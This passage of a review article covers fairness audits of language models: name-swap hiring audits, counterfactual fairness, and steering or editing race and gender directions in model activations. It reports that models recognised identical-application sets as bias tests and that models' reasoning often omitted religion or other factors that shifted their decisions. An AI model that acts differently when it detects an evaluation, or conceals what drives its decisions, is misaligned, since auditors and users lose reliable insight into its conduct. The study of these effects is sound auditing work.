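| *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* | Patients within one model | Strength of encoding | Privacy leakage | −0.035 to 0.035 |
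| Sivakumar and colleagues | Occupations within one model | Stereotyped continuations | Stereotyped answers | At least 0.94 |
| Abdullah X | Language models | Status associations | Difference in candidates' scores | 0.20 |

The high correlations in *Bias after Prompting* support the idea that mismatched measures hid a relationship in earlier work, but they aren't a clean test of it because the internal and output measures used the same occupations and the same kind of sentence. This makes them more likely to agree than a stereotype score and a hiring decision. A better test would keep the models and tasks fixed and change only the measure.

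Noisy datasets also lower correlations. The usual formula is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the internal measure × reliability of the output measure).

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.36, which a study with eight models would usually miss. Probes trained on too little data cause the same problem. But noise is a poor explanation for the five models whose surname effects were measured precisely and were close to zero. Those models seem to have encoded the association but made little use of it in their decisions.

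Differences in base rates can produce the opposite error, a high correlation between encoding strength and output gaps across models that don't use group. Suppose 60% of group a and 30% of group b have a disease, and three models each reduce an X-ray to a single number, 1 for "sick" or 0 for "healthy". Each model has the same error rates in both groups.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Best probe AUC for group | Parity gap | Error-rate gap |
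|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.56 | 12 points | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.59 | 18 points | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.62 | 24 points | 0 |

Encoding strength and the parity gap have a correlation of exactly 1, but only because more accurate models reflect the difference in base rates between groups more closely.

Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring error rates. But error rates can differ for a similar reason if sick patients in one group tend to have milder disease, as younger patients might. Better data on severity would help distinguish this from a shortcut. The quality of images and labels can also differ between groups, which may affect both what a model encodes and which patients it misdiagnoses.

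### What a correlation says about one model

Even a strong correlation leaves a lot of uncertainty about a single model's output gap. If encoding and the output gap are jointly normal with correlation r, the gaps of models with the same encoding have a standard deviation √(1 − r²) times that of all models. For example, if gaps average 15 points with a standard deviation of 5, and r is 0.8, models with average encoding still have gaps that vary around 15 points with a standard deviation of 3.

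| Correlation | Range containing 95% of gaps among models with average encoding |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 25 points |
| 0.59 | 7 to 23 points |
| 0.82 | 9 to 21 points |

At the highest correlation that Yang and colleagues report, the probe narrows the range by less than half. The prediction also depends on the model being similar to those in the study. In the shortcut tests by Brown and colleagues, two sets of models encoded age about equally strongly, but one set was nearly fair and the other very unfair because they were trained on different data. A developer who used the correlation from one set to judge the fairness of a model from the other could be badly wrong.

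If the developer has patients' diagnoses and group labels, measuring the gap directly is more informative than predicting it from a probe. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* similarly treats encoding as a reason to compare a model's performance across groups, not as a fairness violation in itself. A probe is more useful before a hospital has collected those data, when the developer has to choose between several accurate models. The results from the 42 settings favour the model with the weakest encoding, but the hospital would still need to measure the gap on its own patients.

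## Matched-input audits of what a model decides

An auditor can also test a model's decisions directly, without examining its internal features. The auditor changes a cue, such as the name on a résumé or a pronoun in a medical note, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the decision changes. Both versions in a matched pair describe the same qualifications, so the auditor doesn't need to know who could do the job. The test is easy to run, but interpreting the result depends on what else the cue signals and how the auditor asks the question.

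### From job advertisements to language models

The design comes from studies of human employers. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under typically white or typically Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that white names got 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Patrick Kline and co-workers later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

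These researchers compared average callback rates because an employer who received the same résumé under two names might notice. A language model handles each separate request with no memory of the others, so an auditor can submit both versions of every résumé.

Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran a large audit of this kind on Claude 2.0, an early Anthropic model. They generated 70 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, each in 135 versions that varied the person's age, race and gender. Stating race and gender affected the answers more than implying them with a name. But the scenarios had flaws. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* points out that "yes" was supposed to be the good outcome for the person, but one question asked whether to suspend someone's account permanently. If a model said yes to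 that more often for women, the analysis would count it as favouring them. Human raters had seen only 29 of the 70 scenarios.

### Why only changed decisions count

Gao and colleagues made 24,024 pairs of profiles for real US job postings. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in the name. Fourteen models then decided whether each profile should get a callback.

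Suppose that, out of n pairs, a model says yes to both versions of m pairs, to only the white-named version of b pairs, and to only the Black-named version of c pairs. The gap in callback rates is

(m + b)/n − (m + c)/n = (b − c)/n.

Pairs with the same decision cancel out, so all the information about the gap comes from the discordant pairs, where the decisions differ. If race makes no difference, a discordant pair is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

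χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Chance alone pushes this above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

| Model | Yes to white name only (b) | Yes to Black name only (c) | Same decision | Gap | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 22,628 | 2.1 points | 186 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 21,221 | −0.2 points | 0.5 |

GPT-3.5-turbo clearly favoured white names. GPT-oss-120b had almost no average gap, yet its decision changed in 11.7% of pairs, twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo's. GPT-oss-120b gave callbacks to only about 13% of profiles, so roughly 45% of the profiles that got a callback under one name lost it under the other. Kusner and colleagues object to average criteria because an average effect of zero is compatible with harming half of the people and favouring the other half.

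### Telling a name's effect from noise

The changed decisions don't prove that GPT-oss-120b treated individuals differently because of race. Language models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and treated the answers as deterministic, but *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) warns that this setting doesn't guarantee identical answers. The model may also have reacted to particular names for reasons unrelated to race.

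An auditor can separate these explanations by rerunning each résumé unchanged, then with another name from the same group, then with a name from the other group. If 8% of decisions change when the résumé is unchanged, 10% with another white name and 11% with a Black name, race doesn't explain most of the changes.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of clinical AI agents in which six models changed their action in 2.5% to 23.7% of identical reruns. GPT-oss-120b's 11.7% would be unremarkable in that range, though hiring prompts may be more stable than clinical ones.

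Their own audit handled noise better. They gave 24 configurations of 17 models the same pain cases under eight combinations of race and sex. They compared each patient with a white man on the same case and the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, and every difference in pain ratings was reliably within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioid decisions was weaker, and in the first of their two studies they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. Across configurations, the white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

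Comparing more than two groups can also make noise look like bias. Suppose a model says yes to a certain résumé 10% of the time, whatever the name. Two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but six runs will fail to agree 47% of the time, because there are more chances for one to differ. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier draft made this mistake. The draft compared the spread of scores across six race and gender groups with the difference between two identical runs, and treated a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. With normally distributed noise and no bias, the expected ratio is 2.25. A fair comparison would use the spread across six identical runs.

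### Models disagree, and so do questions

Gao and colleagues found that all 13 models released in 2024 or later either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. They suggest that developers' later training reversed an older bias. That may be right, but their only model from 2023 was GPT-3.5-turbo, and one model is too few to show how models of that generation behaved in general.

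*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 on 120 real résumés. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they rated women as more qualified, but most of them offered women lower salaries. The direction of the bias an auditor found would therefore have depended on whether they asked about hiring or pay.

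### What a name carries

People infer more than race and gender from a name. Morla and colleagues found that perceived social class correlated with perceived race among the names in their benchmark. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested favoured names associated with women, older people and white people, as well as popular names. Replacing a common white name with a rarer Black one therefore changes at least two things that models respond to, the name's racial association and its popularity.

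Crossing the attributes helps. Suppose a model gives these scores to one résumé under four names:

| | Upper-class name | Working-class name |
|---|---|---|
| White name | 80 | 74 |
| Black name | 79 | 73 |

In the full table, class accounts for six of the seven points separating an upper-class white name from a working-class Black name. An auditor who compares only those two names may attribute the gap to race. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) describes a design of this kind for gender, using Spanish names with no strong class signal, such as Carla and Rodrigo, and others with one, such as Agustina and Nayareth.

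Even with better names, it is unclear whether a name is the right cue to use. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran 14.8 million prompts in which users asked for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a name, an explicit label, earlier conversations or dialect, then measured how each cue changed the answers compared with a prompt with no cue. The changes for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the same kind of cue was used, but the changes for the same group had a correlation of only about 0.66 across different kinds of cue. The kind of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it signalled. Some of this is expected, because adding any note about the user or any earlier conversation changes the prompt. But the choice of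 cue also changed which group appeared to be favoured. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers than white users with some cues and less favourable answers with others.

Dialect is the cue a name audit is most likely to miss. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that all 19 models tested judged text in African American English less favourably. It suggests that developers may have overcorrected hiring judgements based on names, because a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily" is easy to spot, while leaving less visible biases in place.

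### Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model

Changing a name leaves the rest of a person's life as it was. Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, also changes whatever the attribute caused. For a person with attribute a and other details x, a prediction Ŷ is fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←b}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

U stands for background factors that the attribute doesn't cause. A←b means setting the attribute to b and recalculating everything that depends on it. To do this for a particular person, an analyst first infers that person's background factors from the available data.

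Their example is car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. One racial group also prefers red cars, but its members drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Let U be aggressiveness, let A be 1 for that group and 0 for others, and suppose the preference for red cars is X = U + 2A. If a driver in that group has X = 5, then U must be 3. If the same driver had not been in that group, X would have been 3.

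| Price based on | Actual price | Only the race box changes | Race and its effects change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| X − 2A | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The first rule would pass a matched-pair audit that changes only the race box, and the second would fail it. Under counterfactual fairness, the first rule fails because it overcharges the group for liking red cars, even though it never uses race, and the second passes because it uses race to remove that overcharge. Neither test is a stricter version of the other, so an auditor has to decide which one fits the complaint.

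The verdict also depends on the causal model. Suppose another analyst thinks the group buys more red cars only because nearby dealers stock them, and treats where a driver lives as a fixed background fact. In this model, changing the driver's race leaves the car unchanged, so the first rule passes. Both analysts' models could fit the same records equally well. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the causal equations is a strong assumption. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) argues that the usual causal models, which treat the background factors as independent, often can't produce the correct counterfactuals.

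Defenders of the causal approach reply that every judgement about fairness rests on causal assumptions, and *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) lists making them explicit as an advantage of the approach. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't help an auditor choose between two causal models that fit the data equally well.

### Can anyone change a person's race?

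A more basic objection is that "the same person, but of another race" may not describe anything. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider the claim that Nora would have got a loan if she had not been Latina. To judge it, someone must decide which facts about Nora stay the same, and that decision can determine whether the claim is true. Her income, neighbourhood and family history may all partly result from how society treats Latina women.

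*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) retells an example from the researcher Niki Kilbertus in which an employer rejects a pregnant applicant. The question of whether she would have got the job as a man is ambiguous, because that man could have been born male, could have only seemed male to the interviewer, or could also be pregnant.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that sex and race consist of social relations and meanings, rather than being single traits that cause them. If being a woman partly consists in how others treat women, then it makes no sense to change someone's sex while holding that treatment fixed.

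The dispute over whether race can be a cause is older than machine learning. The statistician Paul Holland held that there is "no causation without manipulation", which would rule out race because nobody can assign it. *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* (2018) rejects this view and sets out several replies. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a bundle of parts, some of which people can change. Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson reinterpret the effect of race as the effect of changing related conditions. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), which applies these ideas to psychological tests, adds Naftali Weinberger's proposal to intervene on signals that reliably track the attribute. Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, calls the objection a "zombie". He argues that some aspects of race could still be causes even though no single intervention changes all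 of them.

These replies work well for narrow claims. If an employer rejects "Lakisha" and accepts "Emily" with the same résumé, the name made the difference, whichever theory of race is correct. They work less well for the broad claim that a decision would have been the same if the applicant had been white all her life. An auditor who reports "changing the name changed 6% of decisions" avoids the problem, but says less about discrimination that works through schools or neighbourhoods.

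*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) tries to account for how gender affects a model's other inputs, such as income. Ordinary situation testing would compare a rejected female applicant with male applicants who have the same income. The paper's method first estimates the income she would have had as a man, then compares her with male applicants who have that income. This estimate requires a causal model.

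Auditors can't run even the narrow test on medical images, because an X-ray has no name to swap. Changing a patient's apparent sex means changing the anatomy, and the anatomy affects the diagnosis. For example, doctors often call a heart enlarged if it is more than half as wide as the chest. A heart 14 cm wide in a chest 29 cm wide has a ratio of 0.48. If image-editing software narrows only the chest, to 27 cm, the ratio becomes 0.52. A model that changes its answer may therefore be correct about the edited image.

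### The same problem inside the model

Some auditors compare a model's internal features, rather than its decisions, for the two versions of a matched pair. They still face the problem of what to hold fixed. If the names "Emily" and "Lakisha" differ in perceived race, class and popularity, any of these differences can affect the features.

Suppose changing a name's perceived race moves the features by (1, 0) and changing its perceived class moves them by (0, 3). Swapping an upper-class white name for a working-class Black one moves them by (1, 3), a distance of about 3.2. An auditor who sees only this total might call it the model's representation of race, although most of it comes from class. A developer who removed this combined direction would mostly remove information about class. The crossed design also helps here, because comparing names of the same class leaves only the race shift,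 (1, 0).

An auditor also can't determine from a model's features which counterfactual matters. In the insurance example, the model's value for X − 2A changes if only the race box changes, but stays the same if the car changes too. Whether this feature counts as invariant therefore depends on the same causal assumptions as whether the price does.

### When the audit itself affects the answer

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question could explain why audits disagree. Martin Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, asking them to rate applicants, make yes-or-no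 decisions about them and rank them in sets of four.

None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction. For hiring, the results rule out a ranking penalty as large as the published one, but they don't for lending or triage.

Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference is within sampling error, so order did not have a reliably larger effect than race or gender. Each group came first equally often, so the order effect didn't create a racial gap here, but it could in an audit that always listed white applicants first.

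When four applications were identical except for names that signalled race, the models always chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of possible purposes. When asked to describe the purpose in their own words, they called it such a test 89% of the time. They gave all four applicants the same rank in every such set. This is the correct result, but it is poor evidence about ordinary use because the test was so easy to recognise.

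These figures need care, because models were just as likely to describe a set as a bias test when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. They seem to have reacted to the rest of the text being identical. On the multiple-choice question, models identified 70% of disguised sets, in which the applications also differed in quality, as bias tests. But they chose the same answer for 74% of similar sets with no demographic contrast, so the list of options probably suggested it. In their own words, models identified only 2% of the disguised sets as bias tests. Disguising the sets therefore seems to work, and a good audit should do it.

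Vohra and Ravikiran also caught an error of their own. Their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications, which had an average rating of 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with white names. This made Black applicants appear to do worse when the instructions were reworded. The apparent penalty vanished when they compared the same applications.

### Influences that the stated reasoning leaves out

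An auditor can find only biases related to the cues they choose to test. A model's written reasoning may not reveal the others, because models often leave out factors that influenced their decisions, as Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) show in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Their automated method has a language model read a few sample applications and propose attributes that might matter. The method then creates two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and applies McNemar's test to the audited model's decisions. It reports an attribute if the decisions shift significantly but the model cites the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs that received different decisions.

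The audit covered seven models deciding on job interviews, loans and university places. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application mentioned a minority religion. Where the decision changed, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version and acceptable in the other.

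The method also found attributes that nobody had listed in advance. One model favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it, and three favoured loan applicants who wrote in better English. The demographic effects all favoured women and minorities, usually by two to six points.

To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply certain biases secretly. The method found 85% of them and correctly set aside every bias the model stated openly. The individual findings are less certain. A third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, and several involve versions of the same attribute. The rewriting can also change more than intended, and a quality check discarded 42% of the proposed attributes for this kind of reason. An unmentioned influence isn't always unfair, since good English, for example, might matter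 for some jobs.

### What the law asks auditors to measure

Official bias audits mostly examine outputs. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's rules direct auditors to compare selection rates or scores across sex and race categories. The federal 80 percent rule is also based on selection rates. Neither requires matched pairs or tests of internal features.

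Gao and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires conformity assessments and continued monitoring. Providers must also supply technical documentation, but Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* that outside auditors can't verify it. These auditors usually can't see a commercial model's features and can only send queries and record answers.

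The result of comparing selection rates depends on whose applications the auditor has. Biswas and colleagues simulated 20 auditors who each held a different sample of online comments and checked whether a model flagged comments about two religious groups equally often. When the samples differed enough, many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction. Matched pairs avoid this problem because both versions come from the same application, but they are easier for a provider to recognise. Biswas and colleagues have to assume that providers answer auditors as they would anyone else.

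### What output audits and feature checks each catch

The two methods can give opposite results for screeners from the example with 24 applicants. A feature check would flag the one-bar screener, even if that screener ignores names, and pass the equal-share screener, which uses them. A matched-pair audit would pass the first and flag the second, which is correct if the question is whether names affect who gets an interview.

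A matched-input audit would still miss the unequal interview rates from the screener that uses the same bar for everyone, because applicants' names don't cause them. If the work test measures ability poorly, those rates may be the more serious problem. To find it, auditors would need to compare the groups' outcomes and have evidence of how well the test measures ability.

Feature checks are more useful when nobody knows which cue to change. A probe trained on applicants' writing can pick up dialect even if nobody listed it as a cue, and the auditor can then change the dialect and see whether the model's decisions change. Feature checks can also inform future uses of the model, whereas a matched-pair result applies to one prompt, one task and one set of cues. But a probe can't show that a model uses the information it encodes.

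## Interventions on race and gender features inside language models

Researchers can test whether a model uses the race or gender information it encodes by changing that information inside the model and checking whether its decisions change. Suppose a probe can predict gender almost perfectly from a résumé screener's features. If researchers overwrite the gender information and the screener still recommends the same people, its decisions probably didn't depend on gender in that form. If many recommendations change, later parts of the model respond to the information that was overwritten.

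An intervention changes the numbers that pass from one layer to the next without changing the model's weights, as retraining would. Researchers need access to these numbers, so they have mostly intervened on open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Pushing, erasing and resetting

Researchers also call the features at each layer of a language model its activations. Write h for the activations at one layer and one token. Given N matched pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, the average difference between the two versions is

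μ = (1/N) Σ (h_i,Black − h_i,white).

This vector is the mean-difference direction. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points the same way, so that h · u is an application's position along the direction. Three common interventions are:

- Steering: h′ = h + αμ
- Ablation: h′ = h − (h · u)u
- Affine editing: h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

Steering shifts every application's position by the same amount, and α sets the strength and sign of the shift. Ablation sets every application's position to zero. Affine editing sets every application's position to b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions.

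Suppose h has only two numbers. The first averages 12 for Black names and 10 for white names, and the second doesn't depend on the name. Then μ is (2, 0), u is (1, 0) and b is 11.

| | White-named application | Black-named application |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 7) | (12, 7) |
| Steering, α = 1 | (12, 7) | (14, 7) |
| Steering, α = 40 | (90, 7) | (92, 7) |
| Ablation | (0, 7) | (0, 7) |
| Affine editing | (11, 7) | (11, 7) |

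Steering at a strength of 1 gives the white-named application the activations of the Black-named one, but a strength of 40 produces activations that no name would. Ablation and affine editing both give the two applications the same activations, but ablation also moves those activations far from the usual range of 10 to 12. That may be why Karvonen and Marks found that ablation left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, while affine editing worked.

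Steering tests whether moving a model's activations along a race or gender direction can change its decision, while ablation and affine editing test whether the model's existing decisions depend on an application's position along that direction.

### 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) steered Gemma-3-12B, a model that had passed a matched-pair audit. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. The model had to approve or deny each application.

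The model approved 27.27% of the white-named applications and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. In 22 pairs the decisions differed, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name, which is what chance would produce. The sample is large enough to rule out an average gap of one percentage point. The model's confidence in its decisions also didn't differ significantly by race.

The difference between the two versions, measured by the length of μ at the last token, rose from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying a racial signal and then suppressing it. But the activations as a whole also grow through the layers. The difference was about 1% of their typical size at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers the racial signal grew no faster than the activations overall.

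The steering test used 100 pairs of applications, in which the model had approved 32 of the white-named applications and 31 of the Black-named ones. Steering pushed the 32 approved white-named applications towards the Black average at strengths from 5 to 40. In layers 18 to 24, a strength of 40 turned nearly all the approvals into denials.

Steering in later layers had little effect, even though μ was longer there. Another test added the late layers' vectors at layer 24 instead, to check whether the late difference was just noise. The vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 decisions at a strength of only 10, which is good evidence that the late vector can affect decisions. This doesn't show that the racial signal becomes more influential in later layers, because the late vector is longer and the same strength therefore gives a bigger push. Steering in the late layers may also have little effect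 because the model has mostly settled its decision by then.

### A one-way effect

The push towards the Black average caused denials, but the reverse push rarely caused approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann call this asymmetry a hidden directional bias. They tested four combinations and expected that a model that treated race symmetrically would give similar results for both groups of approved applications. A simple penalty for being Black would produce different results for the two groups.

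| Application | Push | Expected if the Black direction lowers the approval score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-named, approved | Towards Black | Denials | Nearly all denied at the highest strength |
| Black-named, approved | Towards white | No change | Few changes |
| White-named, denied | Towards Black | No change | Few changes |
| Black-named, denied | Towards white | Approvals | Few changes |

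Three of the four results match the simple penalty. The last one doesn't, but the denied applications may have been too far from approval for the push to change the decision, even though the same push can flip a borderline application.

As a placebo, they repeated the test with pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were much shorter and flipped far fewer decisions, which suggests that changing names alone doesn't explain the main result. But they don't report scaling the placebo vectors to the same length as the racial one, so part of the difference may come from a smaller intervention. Averaging can also shorten a placebo vector, because if the order of the two names in each pair is arbitrary, their differences tend to cancel out even when the model reacts strongly to individual names.

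The pattern didn't fully carry over to other models. Qwen2.5-14B also approved both groups equally, but steering was most effective on applications with Black-associated names and in later layers. Steering Llama-3.1-8B did not reliably flip its decisions, because the model stopped putting most of its probability on the two permitted answers.

### Hidden bias or a strong push?

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing outputs is not enough, because fair outputs can mask biased internal representations. They also found that deliberate tampering could make the model discriminate by race. However the steering results are interpreted, this is a good reason to repeat an audit whenever someone changes a model or its instructions.

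The steering results are weaker evidence of bias in the unaltered model, because steering changed the activations by 5 to 40 times the natural difference between the groups. At the highest strength, a vector that is 1% of the size of the activations becomes 40%. Suppose the rest of the model acts as a linear head with weights w and approves anyone who scores above zero. Changing the name then shifts the average score by w · μ, and steering at strength α shifts it by α times as much. If w · μ is −0.05 and approved applications typically score 1.5, changing the name affects almost no decisions. Steering at strength 40 lowers every score by 2 and turns most approvals into rejections, even though the model's bias is very small.

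The opposite result in Qwen also fits this explanation. If the racial direction happens to overlap slightly with the direction that separates approvals from denials, a strong enough intervention along the racial direction will change decisions, and the sign of the overlap could differ between models. A learned prejudice against Black borrowers would more likely have the same sign in both.

The sample of 32 is less of a problem for the main result, since a flip rate near 100% is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the result comes from a small set of approved applications in one prompt format. On the evidence so far, Gemma-3 can respond to a racial direction in its activations, but it showed no racial gap in these decisions when that direction was at its natural strength.

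### Editing a gap that appears in realistic prompts

The case for examining a model's internal features is stronger when its outputs are unequal. Karvonen and Marks began with hiring prompts in which instructions against discrimination kept racial gaps small. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points. For example, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

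Wherever these gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's culture description made little difference, but changing the form of the answer made more. With Meta's description, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they first wrote out their reasoning. The gap came back when the prompt also called for very selective hiring.

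Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then applied affine editing to four open models. They computed separate race and gender directions from short synthetic scenarios, not from the résumés they would test. They divided each number in a direction by that number's standard deviation, so that activations that vary widely for everyone wouldn't dominate, and then scaled the direction to length 1. At every layer, they reset every token's position along both directions. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5.

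They also tested a cue that ordinary anonymisation would miss, by removing names from the résumés and adding membership of an alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, both historically Black, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a white one. The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced the gap.

Editing the models along the race direction closed the gap, which is good evidence that they were inferring race from the college and using it. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that colleges also differ in prestige and in other ways. But they derived the direction from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, so the edit should not have closed a gap that was only about prestige.

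The edit had some costs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | MMLU score before editing | Change, in points | Interview rate in realistic prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | −0.1 | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | −0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | −1.1 | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | −3.7 | 53.5% → 67.0% |

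Bias correction can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's interview rate, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to it. With equal numbers in each group, closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the lower group would lift the average by 6 points. Closing a gender gap of the same size in the same way would add another 6, for a total of 12. The edit must also have changed something else about how the model evaluated candidates. In simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's rate moved by more than 1.8 points.

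The edit closed the gaps without guaranteeing invariant features, because the groups may still differ along other directions.

### An edit that failed on new prompts

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, short profiles of university and job applicants whose names suggested a race. Gemma admitted white applicants about 15 percentage points more often than Black applicants, and LLaMA hired Asian applicants more than 25 points more often than white applicants.

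Instructions did not reliably reduce racial disparity. The disparity score ranges from 0, where applicants with the same qualifications always get the same decision, to 50, where two of the four racial groups are accepted and two are rejected. Telling Gemma not to discriminate in hiring raised its score from 8.55 to 20.34. Other wordings reduced the score to 0, but only because the model then rejected everyone.

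Instead of averaging differences, they searched for a set of directions, called a subspace, that behaves like the applicant's race. They took two applicants, a source and a target, and computed

h′ = P⊥ h_target + P h_source.

The swap replaces the part of the target applicant's activations inside a subspace with the same part of the source applicant's, and leaves the rest unchanged. The search looks for the subspace in which this swap gives the same decision as putting the source's name on the target's application. Swaps in the best subspaces matched that decision in 74% to 85% of cases. To remove the bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's position in the subspace with the average across applicants of all races. This cut Gemma's disparity by 37% to 57%, and LLaMA's by 32% in admissions.

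Editing a subspace learned from Gemma's admissions decisions also reduced its bias in hiring. But the edits could fail when the prompt used a different template or stated the applicant's race outright. Transfer was even weaker in LLaMA.

Several differences could explain why Karvonen and Marks got better results on new prompts. They used larger models and edited every layer and token, while Nguyen and Tan edited one layer and token at a time. After a single edit, later layers can still get information about the applicant's race from the tokens of the name. Nguyen and Tan's learned subspace was also large, with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so it could have fit peculiarities of one prompt. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered. A developer who edits a deployed model would have to test the edit again on the prompts people use.

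### Steering competence instead of race

Even a successful race edit doesn't show why race changed the decision. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents expertise and tested whether demographic cues shift a person's position along it. To find the direction, they averaged the activations over sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average over sentences from beginners. A person's position along this direction is their expertise score.

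If a cue changes the expertise score by δ, and each unit of that score changes the decision by β, the cue's effect on the decision through expertise is roughly βδ. Steering estimates β, and comparing matched inputs estimates δ. Either can be large while their product is close to zero.

Steering had a clear effect on hiring, tested on 111 IT résumés under names that varied by race and gender:

| Model | Hired after a push towards novice | Hired without steering | Hired after a push towards expert |
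|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The evidence that race or gender changes the expertise score is mixed. When users asked career questions and mentioned their race, the scores varied between groups, but the reading level of the answers hardly changed. In Gemma-2-2B, scores were higher for white and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users, while in Gemma-2-9B they were high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users, so the differences didn't follow one stereotype.

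Fuentes and Mueller write that internal signals in the hiring task differed between groups while hiring rates did not. But they also report in their appendix that expertise scores did not differ significantly, and equal scores would explain equal hiring rates without any hidden bias. The test could also have missed moderate gaps, since the 95% interval for each group's hiring rate in Gemma-2-2B extends about 9 points either way.

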